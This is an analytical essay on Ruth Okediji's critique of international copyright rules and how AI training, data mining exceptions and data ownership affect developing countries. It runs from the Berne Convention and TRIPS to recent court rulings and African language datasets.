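# Ruth Okediji on intellectual property, AI and developing countries

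## Okediji and the international copyright rules she criticises

Ruth Okediji is a Nigerian-born professor at Harvard Law School who studies international intellectual property law and its effects on economic development. She holds the Jeremiah Smith, Jr. chair and, according to Harvard Law School's profile *Ruth Okediji*, co-directs the university's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Bolotnikova, in *Ruth Okediji, intellectual property law expert*, traces her interest in intellectual property to a childhood love of books. Okediji moved from Nigeria to New York at seven, returned to Nigeria for college, earned a doctorate in law at Harvard in 1996 and joined its faculty in 2017. She has advised governments and international bodies, and Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, appointed her to his panel on patents and access to medicines, according to IJM's profile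 *Ruth L. Okediji*.

Okediji argues that intellectual property rules built for rich industrial economies have served developing countries badly. These countries adopted the rules on the promise that industry and culture would flourish, and she thinks the promise has mostly failed. In *Creative Markets and Copyright in the Fourth Industrial Era* (2018), a paper on copyright and AI, she warned that newer technologies may produce the same outcome. Her criticism predates the current wave of AI and is based on how the copyright treaties work.

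### One textbook and the law that governs it

Suppose a public university in a low-income country has 300 medical students who need an anatomy textbook from a London publisher but cannot afford it. May the university photocopy the book for all of them?

The publisher holds a separate copyright in each country, and a local court would apply that country's statute. But treaties limit what a country can put in its statute. Under the Berne Convention, which a group of mostly European states concluded in 1886, every member must give authors from other member countries a minimum set of exclusive rights, including the rights to copy and to translate. Protection normally lasts for the author's life plus fifty years, and authors don't have to register. So the London firm can object to the photocopying even if it has never sold a copy in the country.

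The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the UN agency where governments negotiate copyright and patent treaties. In 1994 governments also brought much of this subject into trade law, through the World Trade Organization agreement known as TRIPS. TRIPS includes the Berne Convention's main copyright rules, requires members to enforce them at home, and lets members bring each other before a trade panel. A poor country that ignores publishers' rights now risks losing access to export markets.

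Copyright does not cover facts, however, so a local professor may write a rival anatomy textbook that explains the same facts in other words. The law also allows some uses of a protected work without the owner's permission, known as limitations and exceptions. A lecturer may quote from the London book. Where national law permits, she may also show parts of it to illustrate a class, and the library may copy pages for preservation. The United States has a more open-ended exception, fair use, which courts apply case by case, while many other countries list the permitted uses.

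Any new exception a country adds must pass the three-step test. It must cover only certain special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. Under Berne the test applied only to the right of reproduction, but TRIPS extended it to all of the owner's economic rights. An exception for copying a whole textbook for a whole class seems unlikely to pass, since textbook publishers make their money by selling textbooks to students.

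Okediji (2006), in *The International Copyright System*, a study for a Geneva think tank and the UN's trade and development agency, identified an imbalance in this design. Every member must grant owners specific rights, but the exceptions are vague and, apart mainly from the right to quote, optional. The public does not benefit from the optional exceptions until a government legislates for them. Berne also allows members to make side agreements on copyright only if these give authors more extensive rights or at least do not contradict the Convention, so two poor countries cannot agree between themselves to give authors fewer rights than it requires.

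Okediji does see some flexibility in the rules. In her reading, the three-step test arguably does not affect the quotation and teaching uses that Berne permits in separate articles, which have their own requirement of "fair practice". But those articles help the lecturer who already has the book and do little for the 300 students who don't. The students need what Okediji calls "bulk access", meaning enough copies at prices people can pay, which she considers the most urgent copyright need of developing countries.

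Only one instrument in international copyright law addresses bulk access directly: the Appendix that governments added to Berne in 1971. It allows a developing country to license the copying or translation of a foreign work against the owner's wishes, for payment. Applied to the anatomy book, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The country sets up an authority that can issue licences.
2. Whoever wants to copy the book asks the London firm for permission and gets a refusal, or shows that the firm cannot be found.
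3. Three years must pass after first publication, the period for scientific works. For most other books it is five, and for fiction, poetry, drama and music it is seven.
4. A further grace period follows. If the firm starts selling the book locally at a reasonable price in that time, no licence can issue.
5. A version in the local language needs a separate licence, on different conditions.

By 2004 only thirteen countries had told WIPO they were interested in using the Appendix. Okediji calls the Appendix a failure, and it is hard to disagree, since a medical school that has to wait three years or more for a textbook may well choose another one.

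She also considered competition law, because TRIPS lets governments act against abusive licensing. Her example shows why this route is narrow. If a publisher cut its price by 75 per cent in a country where most people still could not pay, students would still lack the book, but the publisher would have done nothing abusive for the government to act against.

### From TRIPS to a transfer of wealth

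Okediji's central claim, in the summary of her 2018 paper, is that the heavier rules in TRIPS changed the terms of access to knowledge goods (her term for books, software, inventions and other products whose value lies in information). She says this change widened the technological gap between South and North and "resulted in wealth transfers to net exporters of technology". She gives no figures alongside this claim. Most of the reasoning is in her other work, especially *The Limits of International Copyright Exceptions for Developing Countries* (Okediji, 2019), an article she adapted from a 2017 book chapter.

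Okediji argues that TRIPS obliges countries that own little protected knowledge to grant and enforce the same basic rights as countries that own a great deal. An importing country therefore has to pay the foreign owner, find a substitute or go without. Paying sends money abroad, but going without causes damage that comes later and is probably larger, because fewer people learn what they need to use and improve foreign technology. Here she relies on the economists Paul Romer and Robert Lucas, whose growth models treat accumulated knowledge and skill as sources of long-run growth. A country with fewer trained doctors and engineers absorbs less of the next round of technology, falls further behind and has even more to import.

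The history of copyright also supports her criticism. The United States stayed out of Berne for about a century, during which it had cheap access to foreign books and built its own publishing industry. The first version of Berne was also less strict than today's. It limited the translation right to ten years and left national rules on educational uses in place. Countries that industrialised early could adapt copyright to their stage of development, which TRIPS members have far less freedom to do.

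Okediji's own writing suggests caution about how much of the gap TRIPS can explain. She says that technology had spread only slowly to developing countries over more than five decades, which include many years before the 1994 agreement. She grants that corruption, weak institutions and poor infrastructure appear to be far bigger obstacles than copyright. She also notes that many governments have not used freedoms they already have, such as the leeway to allow translations into local languages. She attributes this partly to a shortage of legal expertise and partly to fear of retaliation. Wealthy trading partners have threatened reprisals over lawful exceptions, in patents for example, and in her view this has produced a culture of intimidation. Her explanation is plausible, but it makes political pressure a cause alongside the treaty text.

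The one-sentence claim also omits a difference between copyright and patents. In 2006 Okediji wrote that, outside the digital setting, there is little reason to presume monopoly power over most copyrighted works, because anybody may reuse the ideas in them. A patent on a medicine blocks rival versions of the pill, but copyright in an anatomy book doesn't stop others from writing their own. She adds that substitutes are often missing in poor countries anyway, because demand is weak and logistics are bad. Still, the wealth transfer is easier to believe for patented technology and software than for books.

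### What royalty statistics can show

Official statistics cover part of the flow. Each country's balance of payments, the record of its transactions with the rest of the world, lists royalties and licence fees as "charges for the use of intellectual property". The World Bank publishes the totals by country income group, and the broad pattern fits the direction of Okediji's claim. High-income countries receive nearly all the payments, low-income countries receive almost nothing, and developing countries as a group pay more than they receive.

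However, in the same statistics, high-income countries also make most of the payments, largely to one another, and the poorest countries pay very little in absolute terms. Among developing countries, the middle-income ones run the big deficits. China has for many years paid far more in these charges than it received, and it closed much of its technology gap over the same years, so a country can evidently catch up while paying royalties abroad.

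Royalty totals also can't show what TRIPS caused. A country's payments might rise because it pays more for the same technology or because it gets more technology. Multinational firms also place their patents and trademarks in low-tax countries such as Ireland, so some of the recorded flow reflects tax planning. The royalty line also leaves a lot out, as the textbook example shows. If the university buys 300 printed copies, customs officers record an import of goods. If it pays the publisher for a licence to photocopy, the fee appears as a charge for intellectual property. If it does without the book, the statistics show zero, although this is the loss that worries Okediji most. The figures therefore support a modest version of her claim, that payments flow towards technology exporters, but they can't establish the larger claim that TRIPS widened the gap.

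### Do stronger rights bring investment?

Defenders of TRIPS answer that countries get something in return for the payments. A firm that trusts the courts to protect its patents will license its technology or build a factory, and it will train local staff without fearing that they will leave with its secrets. In the textbook example, a publisher that doesn't expect mass photocopying has more reason to print a cheap local edition.

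Okediji accepts part of this. She writes that enforceable rights influence what kinds of cultural goods firms invest in, how much they invest and where, and that shared basic rules help knowledge goods cross borders. Firms act as though the rights are worth having. Patent applications worldwide passed three million in 2016, 8.3 per cent more than the year before, and Okediji notes that filings rose in developing countries too. Filings are weak evidence of investment, however. The rate of filings by foreign applicants is rising in middle-income developing countries, and Okediji reads high rates of foreign filing as usually a way to secure a market and hold off local competitors. Many low-income countries have no office that examines patents, and they grant the full term to anyone who registers.

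The United States built creative industries before it gave foreign authors full protection, which counts against the strong form of the reply. But it had other advantages, so one case doesn't settle much. In their foreword, the publishers of the 2006 study called the evidence on intellectual property, innovation and growth "limited and inconclusive". Thirteen years later, Okediji wrote that the link between intellectual property and development was not much better understood than it had been in the independence era. This uncertainty weakens both the promise made to developing countries and any confident claim that the rules made them poorer.

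The reply is probably strongest for countries with customers who can pay and engineers who can use licensed technology. It is weakest for the university with 300 students and no budget, because a publisher won't serve a market where sales can't cover the cost of printing, however certain its legal rights are.

### Law built around a single author

Okediji's other main claim, made in the 2018 paper, is that legal frameworks transplanted from elsewhere cannot recognise or support creative cultures that depart from a "single-author (largely European) model". She argues that this is partly why knowledge goods contribute less to growth in developing countries than they could. Copyright doctrine developed around an identifiable author who produces an original work, often in fixed form, and then sells it, so it fitted oral and communal traditions poorly. Colonial governments introduced many of developing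 countries' copyright laws, and international agencies later helped to draft their successors. She told Bolotnikova that "it's as though we've created a system" in which work matters only if it comes from a Western literary culture.

Her best example is Nollywood, the Nigerian film industry, which some sources rank among the world's three largest. Okediji says its investors and film-makers rely on kinship, reputation and the prospect of dealing with each other again, and hardly at all on copyright. In her account, borrowing and remixing are normal, and producers stay ahead by competing hard. She makes a similar point about tecnobrega, a style of dance music from the Brazilian Amazon that spreads through networks of distributors.

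The two cases show that a large creative industry can grow with copyright playing only a minor role, but not that copyright would have held it back. Okediji mentions in a footnote that people in Nollywood have persistently asked for stronger protection. Perhaps informal ties work well until an industry reaches a certain size, after which outside investors want contracts and enforceable rights. Her argument allows for this, since she expects that copyright could help such industries in the long run if the rules were first reconciled with local institutions.

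In 2006 Okediji surveyed national laws and listed ten widely accepted copyright exceptions, including personal use, quotation, library copying and educational use, which she thought every country should have to recognise. In her 2017 chapter, *Reframing International Copyright Exceptions and Limitations as Development Policy*, and the article that grew out of it, she is less satisfied with the familiar list. She argues that most existing exceptions protect liberty by letting individuals quote, criticise and report the news. These are worth having, but a country short of teachers and libraries needs exceptions that work for institutions and at scale. She calls these exceptions "development-inducing" and would put them first while money and political influence are scarce.

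Free speech and a free press arguably also help countries to develop, and Okediji wants those exceptions strengthened too, but her ranking is about where a small delegation in Geneva should focus its effort. Even a generous new exception for education might not make the 300 copies free. Okediji accepts that countries are not allowed to make a use free where the treaties require payment, so for whole textbooks the realistic aim may be a quick licence at a price the university can afford.

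## How AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries

Okediji's 2018 paper discusses three areas where digital technology strains copyright: works made by machines, the resale of digital goods, and exceptions such as fair use. She wrote it four years before ChatGPT was released, and most of it concerns digital trade in general. Developing countries come up mainly in the introduction and conclusion, so readers have to work out much of the link between these three problems and global inequality themselves.

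Okediji writes that automation could spread development more evenly, but may "replicate or likely exacerbate existing technology and welfare gaps". As evidence of unequal access to technology, she notes that between 20 and 40 per cent of people in some of the least developed countries did not own a mobile phone in 2016. This shows an unequal starting point but not that copyright makes things worse, so the case against copyright depends on the three problems.

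### Works without a human author

Copyright protects "original" works, and most countries set a low standard for originality. US courts require independent creation and a minimal degree of creativity, while French courts look for the imprint of the author's personality. The Berne Convention doesn't define originality. The usual economic argument for copyright is that people would write fewer books if anybody could copy them, so the public puts up with higher prices for a limited time.

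Machines do not need copyright to encourage them to create. Okediji's examples include The Next Rembrandt, a painting that a 3D printer produced after a computer had learned patterns in Rembrandt's work. The programmer, the user or the machine might have a claim to such a work. Okediji would deny the machine's claim unless scientists agree that machines respond to copyright's incentives, and she thinks the user has a better claim than the programmer where the user supplies the creative content. She also suggests that AI-made works may need to meet a higher standard of originality, and she asks whether strong rights with low requirements for protection would lead to overproduction.

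Countries already disagree about whether copyright can cover works made without a human author. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings, and a federal appeals court upheld that position in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. Britain, Ireland and New Zealand give the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. Okediji fears that firms will place their AI output wherever the rules suit them best.

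She doesn't say who would lose in a developing country, and the answer probably depends on local law. Suppose a US firm generates ten thousand school readers in Swahili. If Kenya protects them by copyright, its schools pay for books that cost very little to write. Otherwise, any local printer can copy them, which helps schools but leaves Kenyan authors competing with very cheap books. India and South Africa already have provisions like Britain's, though neither Berne nor TRIPS clearly required them. Developing countries can therefore still largely avoid this problem through their own statutes, if trading partners let them.

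### From owning a copy to renting access

Okediji's second problem concerns the first sale doctrine, also called exhaustion. Once someone lawfully buys a copy of a book, the copyright owner can't control what happens to that copy. In 1908 the US Supreme Court applied this rule against a publisher that had sued a shop for reselling its books at a discount. Second-hand bookshops and lending libraries depend on the rule. The 300 medical students who can't afford a new anatomy textbook might manage with used copies bought from earlier students.

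The first sale doctrine fits digital files badly because it covers only the passing on of an existing copy, and sending a file makes a new one. ReDigi ran a website where people resold songs they had bought on iTunes. In 2013 a federal court in New York held that each transfer infringed the record company's right of reproduction. By contrast, the EU's highest court had ruled in 2012 that a firm could resell Oracle software licences whose first buyers had paid once for unlimited use. But many sellers now offer only a licence, with terms that forbid resale.

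Publishers can fairly reply that a used e-book is as good as a new one, so a single copy could replace many sales. Licensing also makes it easier to charge poor customers less, and resale can undermine such discounts. In *Kirtsaeng*, a 2013 case that Okediji cites, the US Supreme Court allowed a student to resell cheap foreign editions of textbooks in the United States. A publisher that expects its Nairobi edition to be resold in Boston has a reason to raise the Nairobi price. Licensing could therefore help poor countries, but only where publishers offer them lower prices.

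Okediji briefly links this to development herself. The treaties let each country set its own exhaustion rules, but she argues that knowledge goods will reach markets already short of them only if there is international support for public access. She worries most about libraries and archives, which lack a comprehensive set of mandatory exceptions. It seems reasonable to infer that libraries in poor countries are the most exposed, because a library whose budget isn't renewed keeps its printed books but may immediately lose its licensed collection.

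AI services take this further, although Okediji doesn't discuss them in these terms. A company that pays to use a model on somebody else's servers never receives a copy of the model, so it has nothing to resell or to keep using if the price goes up.

### Exceptions that users can't reach

Okediji's third problem is that a legal exception may exist and still help no one. Exceptions can be very useful. US courts held that search engines could copy photographs to show as thumbnails, which made image search possible. In 2016 the Delhi High Court let a copy shop make course packs for Delhi University students, over the objections of Oxford University Press and two other publishers. This ruling would help the 300 students more than anything in the Berne Appendix, at least in courses that need chapters from several books.

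Technical locks can block such uses. A 1998 US statute bans people from breaking a lock that controls access to a work, even if they want to use the work lawfully. A lecturer may be entitled to copy a page of an encrypted e-book but still break the law by decrypting it. The United States has promoted similar rules in trade negotiations. Okediji doesn't trace the effect on poor countries, but a university that can't afford a second, unlocked version has fewer ways around the lock.

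Online platforms create a similar difficulty. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with a database of copyrighted material and lets the copyright owner block a matching video or collect the money it earns. When Okediji wrote, the uploader could appeal, but the claimant decided the appeal. She objects that this happens before any legal procedure starts, so a fair use argument may never reach a judge.

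Her most interesting point is that companies that made "tremendous gains" from copyright exceptions are now "essential arbiters" of how others produce and share work. Google, for example, won the right to show other people's images in search results without permission, and its subsidiary YouTube now applies its own rules to other people's videos. Meta is a newer example, though not one she gives. It relied on fair use to train its Llama models on books, but its licence for Llama 2 barred users from using Llama's output to improve rival language models. Meta relaxed that term in 2024.

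Okediji also argued that if fair use covers AI training, wealth may move from ordinary internet users to the corporations that are "training their AI replacements", but if it doesn't, copyright becomes a serious obstacle to the technology. She doubted that fair use, which allows only a yes or a no, could settle the matter. She discusses internet users in general, but a developing country whose writers supply text and whose firms buy the finished product would lose out if fair use covered training.

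### What US courts have decided about training

Okediji thought US courts might extend fair use to AI training, and in June 2025 two federal judges in California did so. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. He also allowed Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought in bulk. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, and the settlement was approved in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026).

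In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's use of thirteen authors' books was highly transformative, meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the originals. The authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, and PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that the record contained no evidence of it. Authors with better evidence might still win. The thirteen have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In October 2026 he took over three later suits, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

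The first US appellate ruling on fair use and AI training data went against the AI developer, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that no longer operates, had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points in court opinions. It lost in February 2025, in the first US decision on the question, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. The judges called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross had built a direct competitor to Westlaw, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

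The ruling's reach is disputed. Mills takes it to mean that training isn't fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. That is probably too broad. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but also reports that lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in such cases almost at once. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises even the narrow result, arguing that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright where there are very few ways to express an idea. If courts adopt the broad reading, developers will need licences, which the richest laboratories can most easily afford.

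Both halves of Okediji's dilemma have partly come true so far. Training on lawfully bought books costs a developer the price of the books, and authors get paid mainly when a company has used pirated copies. The Anthropic settlement, at roughly $3,000 a book, covered only works registered with the US Copyright Office within set deadlines. Foreign authors can sue in the United States without registering, but they can't claim the fixed statutory damages that made the case so expensive for Anthropic. A Kenyan novelist whose book was among the pirated copies would have received nothing unless she or her publisher had registered it with the US office.

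### Training rules in other countries

Text and data mining is the legal term for copying large numbers of works and analysing them by computer, and it includes collecting material to train AI. National rules on it differ considerably. The table shows the rules as of 2025, except for the US entry, which also covers the Ross appeal.

| Place | Main rule | Can a company train a commercial model without permission? |
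|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use | Often yes so far, but pirated copies and direct competition with the source count against it |
| European Union | A 2019 directive with one exception for research bodies and another for everybody else | Yes, with lawful access, unless the owner has opted out |
| Japan | An exception, in force since 2019, for uses that don't aim at enjoying the work itself | Yes, unless the use unreasonably harms the owner |
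| Kenya | Fair dealing for listed purposes, including scientific research | Doubtful |
| Nigeria | A 2022 statute with an open list of fair dealing purposes and a US-style fairness test | Possibly, but the research purpose is limited to non-commercial work |
| Brazil | A list of exceptions in a 1998 statute, with none for data mining | Probably not |

Okediji thought an exception for commercial AI research "relatively unlikely in Europe", but the EU adopted one the following year. Japan has a broader one. The richer places in the table have moved towards allowing commercial training, while the three developing countries give companies only a weak or uncertain defence. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would let research institutions mine texts but require commercial developers to pay.

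No treaty clearly forbids Kenya from copying Japan's exception, though Kenya's version would have to pass the three-step test, as Japan's does. Critics of TRIPS usually complain that rich countries force strict rules on poor ones, but Kenya's weaker position may owe more to slow legislation than to international rules. One reason legislation is slow, though, is the small number of copyright specialists, which Okediji describes in her other work.

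### One dataset, two developers

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco and a start-up in Nairobi both want to sell Kenyan farmers an AI assistant that speaks Swahili. Each copies the same dataset of 20,000 Swahili books and two million news articles without asking permission.

Copyright is territorial, so US law governs the copying in San Francisco. The laboratory can cite two favourable trial rulings on training. Its main risk is that some of the books came from pirate sites. It can reduce that risk by buying printed copies and scanning them, and if it loses in court, it can probably afford to settle.

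Kenyan law governs the copying in Nairobi. The start-up could argue that its work is scientific research, but a commercial product for farmers is a doubtful fit for that term, and Kenyan courts have offered little guidance. This uncertainty may make it hard for the start-up to raise money, even if no Kenyan publisher ever sues. Okediji cites a 2016 report in which 75 per cent of investors said they were uncomfortable investing in businesses with ambiguous legal rules. If the San Francisco laboratory sells its assistant in Kenya, Kenyan farmers will be paying a foreign company for a product made partly from Kenyan texts. The example isn't Okediji's, but it illustrates the pattern she worries about.

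The start-up could get around this by renting servers in Virginia and doing its copying there, where US law would probably apply, then bringing home only the trained model. Whether the model itself counts as a copy of the books is unsettled. The English High Court held in November 2025 that an image model which didn't store the photographs in its training set was not an infringing copy, but a Munich court ruled a week later that song lyrics memorised by a model were infringing copies. Renting abroad would also replace the payment the start-up avoided with one to a US cloud company.

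Adding a Japanese-style exception to Kenyan law would help the start-up but not the people who wrote the 20,000 books, because both developers could copy the books without owing the writers anything. Whether the writers should have a say is a separate question.

### Does copyright matter more than computing power?

One objection is that the Nairobi start-up has bigger problems than copyright. Training a leading model from scratch takes thousands of specialised chips, engineers whom US firms are also trying to hire, and reliable electricity. Hundreds of millions of people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from US institutions in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. Private AI investment that year was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al.,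 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15 per cent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the broad picture isn't in much doubt. Oxford University researchers counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI in 2025.

Comparing countries by their copyright rules supports the objection. Japan has had one of the world's most permissive exceptions for AI training since 2019, yet it has produced far fewer leading models than the United States or China. China came second without any general exception for data mining. A permissive statute therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for producing leading models. The gap is also not simply between North and South, because China is one of the two leaders and most rich countries are far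 behind both.

I think the objection is right about building leading models from scratch.

The argument is weaker for most of what a small firm would do, because hardly any start-up needs to train such a model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that lets anybody download it, change it and sell the result. According to the Stanford report, the price of using a model that performs about as well as the original ChatGPT fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

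Cheap and open models are evidence against the more pessimistic version of Okediji's diagnosis. The Nairobi start-up can take an open model and train it further on Swahili text with a modest amount of rented computing power. It also benefits from copying for which a foreign developer took the legal risk. An agricultural adviser who uses the resulting model benefits whether or not Kenya produces a leading model of its own.

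But this also makes copyright more important to the start-up than the objection implies. Once the model is free and the computing is affordable, the firm mainly lacks good local text, and most recent Swahili books and news articles are under copyright. Legal doubt about using them hardly mattered when the firm had no chips, but it could now determine whether the product gets built. The firm would also still depend on foreign developers, who can stop releasing new models or attach stricter terms to the next one.

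## Who controls the data, and whose knowledge is missing

The state holds some of the local data that the Nairobi start-up lacks, such as rainfall records, soil surveys and crop prices. Okediji wrote about government data in *Government as Owner of Intellectual Property?* (2016), an essay on US copyright law and "big data". Her later remarks on AI training concern the stories and speech of communities that rarely appear in written collections.

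### When the state gives its data away

Under an open data policy, a government publishes its data for anyone to use for free. Okediji supports such policies but thinks they are incomplete. If a firm turns the published data into an app or an annotated database, it owns the copyright in that product by default. Few open data policies address who owns these products or what the public pays for them.

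The public may therefore pay twice, first through the taxes that fund the data and then through the price of the product. Okediji calls this a "second-level tax". She says private ownership of the products is arguably the worst outcome for public welfare and also the most likely.

Suppose Kenya's weather service publishes forty years of rainfall records, and a company uses them to build a forecasting app that it sells to farmers. The farmers' taxes paid for the records but not the software, so part of the app's price pays for something new. Okediji accepts that some users may have to pay. The records also stay free, so a second company could build a rival app and push the price down. Her complaint is stronger where only one or two firms have the computers and engineers to use the data, because free release then mostly benefits those firms.

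This is why she concludes that "public domain status is not synonymous with the public welfare". A government that gives up all rights in its work can't ask for anything in return. If it keeps the copyright, it can demand a low price or special terms for schools. Ownership needn't reduce access, either. In Britain the Crown owns the copyright in what its officials produce, but many departments allow any use, including commercial use, if the user names the source. In the US, works by federal employees have no copyright, but agencies can take over copyrights from contractors, and the federal government received 1,024 patents in 2014.

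Okediji sketches three policies and would let a government choose between them for each dataset:

- **Open:** The government releases the data freely. Firms keep the copyright in their products but must distribute them free of charge under open licences.
- **Conditional:** The government releases the data on terms that bring the public a return. Her model is the US National Institutes of Health, which require the researchers they fund to put accepted papers in a free online archive.
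- **Proprietary:** The government keeps ownership and licenses the data on terms that depend on what the data is for.

Okediji wants firms to keep investing, but a firm that must give its product away under the open policy gains little from owning it. She also says that products should reach the public "at marginal cost or not much more". This raises the same problem, because supplying an app to one more user costs almost nothing. The health institutes' rule works partly because scientists don't earn their living by selling their papers.

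Rainfall figures are facts, so a government can't rely on copyright to stop a firm from using them. To restrict that use, the government would need the firm to accept a contract before downloading the data, and the contract wouldn't bind anyone who got the figures from a third party.

Okediji discusses developing countries only briefly. Many former British colonies inherited Crown copyright, and few of them have open data policies. She thinks their governments often keep Crown copyright out of habit, and calls state copyright that only blocks access a "deadweight loss". For these countries, the first step would be to release more data. She adds that under TRIPS every government is free to decide how it owns and licenses its own works.

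The argument about paying twice is probably stronger in a poor country, because the firm that builds the app is more likely to be foreign and to take its profits abroad. But a small weather service has less to bargain with than the US government, and it may have nobody to check whether a licensee keeps its promises. States can also use ownership to censor, and Okediji identifies censorship as one of the earliest uses of copyright.

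### Missing from the data, or taken without asking

Okediji discussed AI training data with Greg Leppert, executive director of the Institutional Data Initiative at Harvard Law School Library. The initiative helps libraries and other institutions publish their collections for AI training. The event listing, Harvard Law School's *Pathways for Diverse Data in AI* (2025), gives the date as 22 October 2025 and names the library's head, Amanda Watson, as moderator. The school's later write-up names Leppert as moderator instead, but presumably describes the same event.

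According to the write-up, Okediji said that huge parts of the world's population are missing from the data, and that Africa has been "so badly misrepresented, not represented, partially represented". She gave no figures, but the language statistics of Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies much of the text for language models, support her claim. English accounts for more than 40% of its pages, while Swahili, with perhaps 100 million speakers, accounts for well under 0.1%.

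She also said that "the vast majority of the world is not actually a literary culture". Most adults can read, so she presumably means that communities pass on much of what they know through speech and practice. If so, scanning more books would help only a little. It could even worsen misrepresentation, since many of a Western library's older books on Kenya are likely to be by colonial officials and missionaries.

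Okediji also complained that companies have often taken data without the knowledge or permission of the people who put it online. If companies collected less data for this reason, it would be harder to address her first complaint, that Africans are missing from it. Her answer is to treat data as the product of a partnership, in which communities would authorise the recording of their stories and users would credit the community a story came from. She also wants sub-Saharan countries to rethink their laws on privacy and property.

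Privacy law can already give people some control over their data. Okediji called the region's privacy jurisprudence "pretty shallow", which is fair for case law, but Kenya has had a data protection statute since 2019. In May 2025 its High Court ordered the company behind Worldcoin, which had scanned Kenyans' irises in return for cryptocurrency, to delete the data because it had not obtained valid consent. But privacy statutes protect data about identifiable individuals, which doesn't include folk tales.

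Attribution, though easy to require of a dataset, is hard to require of a chatbot because its answers may draw on millions of texts at once. Requiring permission works only if someone has the authority to give it. The elders of a clan might authorise the recording of a ceremony, but nobody can give permission on behalf of all Swahili speakers, who live in several countries.

Okediji warned that local control could produce data silos, or separate collections that nobody can combine. She hopes countries will agree on basic principles because they all want good information from language models. That may be optimistic, since the companies that already have the most data need an agreement least.

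### Knowledge that a community wants to keep

Okediji had worked for years on similar questions about traditional knowledge, the knowledge and cultural expression that a community holds and passes on, often orally. Examples include ceremonial songs and remedies made from local plants. Such knowledge usually has no identifiable author and is too old to patent, so many lawyers treat it as part of the public domain.

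In *Traditional Knowledge and the Public Domain*, Okediji (2018) argues that the public domain, properly applied, doesn't prevent the protection of traditional knowledge, and she proposes a "custom-built" public domain for it. In a passage on a University of British Columbia course page, she argues that treating all traditional knowledge as free material breaks intellectual property law's own principles, including non-discrimination and respect for moral rights, such as an author's right to credit.

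She favours a tiered approach, which governments have discussed at WIPO for years. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) lists the four categories as sacred, secret, narrowly diffused and widely diffused, with stronger protection for knowledge that fewer people share. A remedy known only to one village's healers would get more protection than one that every market trader sells. This seems sensible, though the category may depend on how the knowledge got out. If an anthropologist published a secret song in 1930 without permission, a rule based only on diffusion would give the song less protection because of that breach.

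A 1998 Australian case shows how far existing law can go. After a company printed an Aboriginal artist's painting on fabric, a federal court held that the artist owed his clan a duty to protect the ritual knowledge in the painting, but it refused to make the clan a co-owner of the copyright. Okediji's *Grafting Traditional Knowledge onto a Common Law System* (2021) finds a similar pattern across copyright, patents, consumer protection and privacy, where claimants won some protection, but only by translating their claims into terms close to those of ordinary intellectual property. Her 2020 chapter, *Traditional Knowledge and Private Law*, argues that the harm itself differs from the kind intellectual property law usually deals with, since lost sales aren't the main harm to a clan whose sacred design appears on a tablecloth.

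Okediji campaigns for cheaper books and wants publishers to have less control over knowledge, but she wants some communities to have more. In *Protecting Indigenous Knowledge in Intellectual Property Law*, a 2022 interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, she said she was fighting her own publisher over a copyright casebook that cost $300. She also criticised modern law for treating knowledge only as a good to trade, when many Indigenous communities consider some of it sacred.

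The two positions are compatible in most cases, because a publisher has already offered its anatomy textbook to the world and is arguing about the price, while a clan may never have offered its song to anybody. They are harder to reconcile when secret knowledge is useful to others, such as a plant remedy that could treat a disease elsewhere. The right to benefit from science, which Okediji defends, supports disclosing the remedy, but the community's right to self-determination supports letting it keep the remedy secret.

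*Is the Public Domain Just?* (Okediji, 2022) offers a partial answer. Okediji criticises both property and the public domain because each depends on disrupting the places and cultures that stand in the way of industrial society's idea of welfare. In their place she proposes "biblical stewardship", a framework based on the Jewish and Christian belief that God made human beings in his image. Communities would control their knowledge but also answer for how they manage and share it, and they couldn't sign agreements that undermine plant, animal or human life. The idea that control brings duties doesn't depend on the theology, which may not persuade a secular government. Somebody would still have to decide when a community has failed in those duties, and communities with long experience of colonial rule may not trust a state to do so.

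### African language data from JW300 to NOODL

Masakhane is a network of African researchers who build language technology for African languages. In her February 2025 talk *The NOODL license*, Melissa Omino said the network had found very little usable text online. Omino heads a centre for intellectual property and technology law at Strathmore University in Nairobi. One useful source was JW300, a dataset of religious texts that the Jehovah's Witnesses had translated into hundreds of languages. When Masakhane asked Omino's team whether it could use the texts, the lawyers found that the website's copyright notice excluded text and data mining. The owner was an organisation registered in Pennsylvania, so Masakhane gave up the dataset.

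The researchers asked how a US organisation could own African languages. It owned only its translations, and anyone can still write in Yoruba. But developers need parallel text, and if almost nobody else has published much of it, owning the translations comes close to controlling the language for them. A broader copyright exception for data mining might have saved the project.

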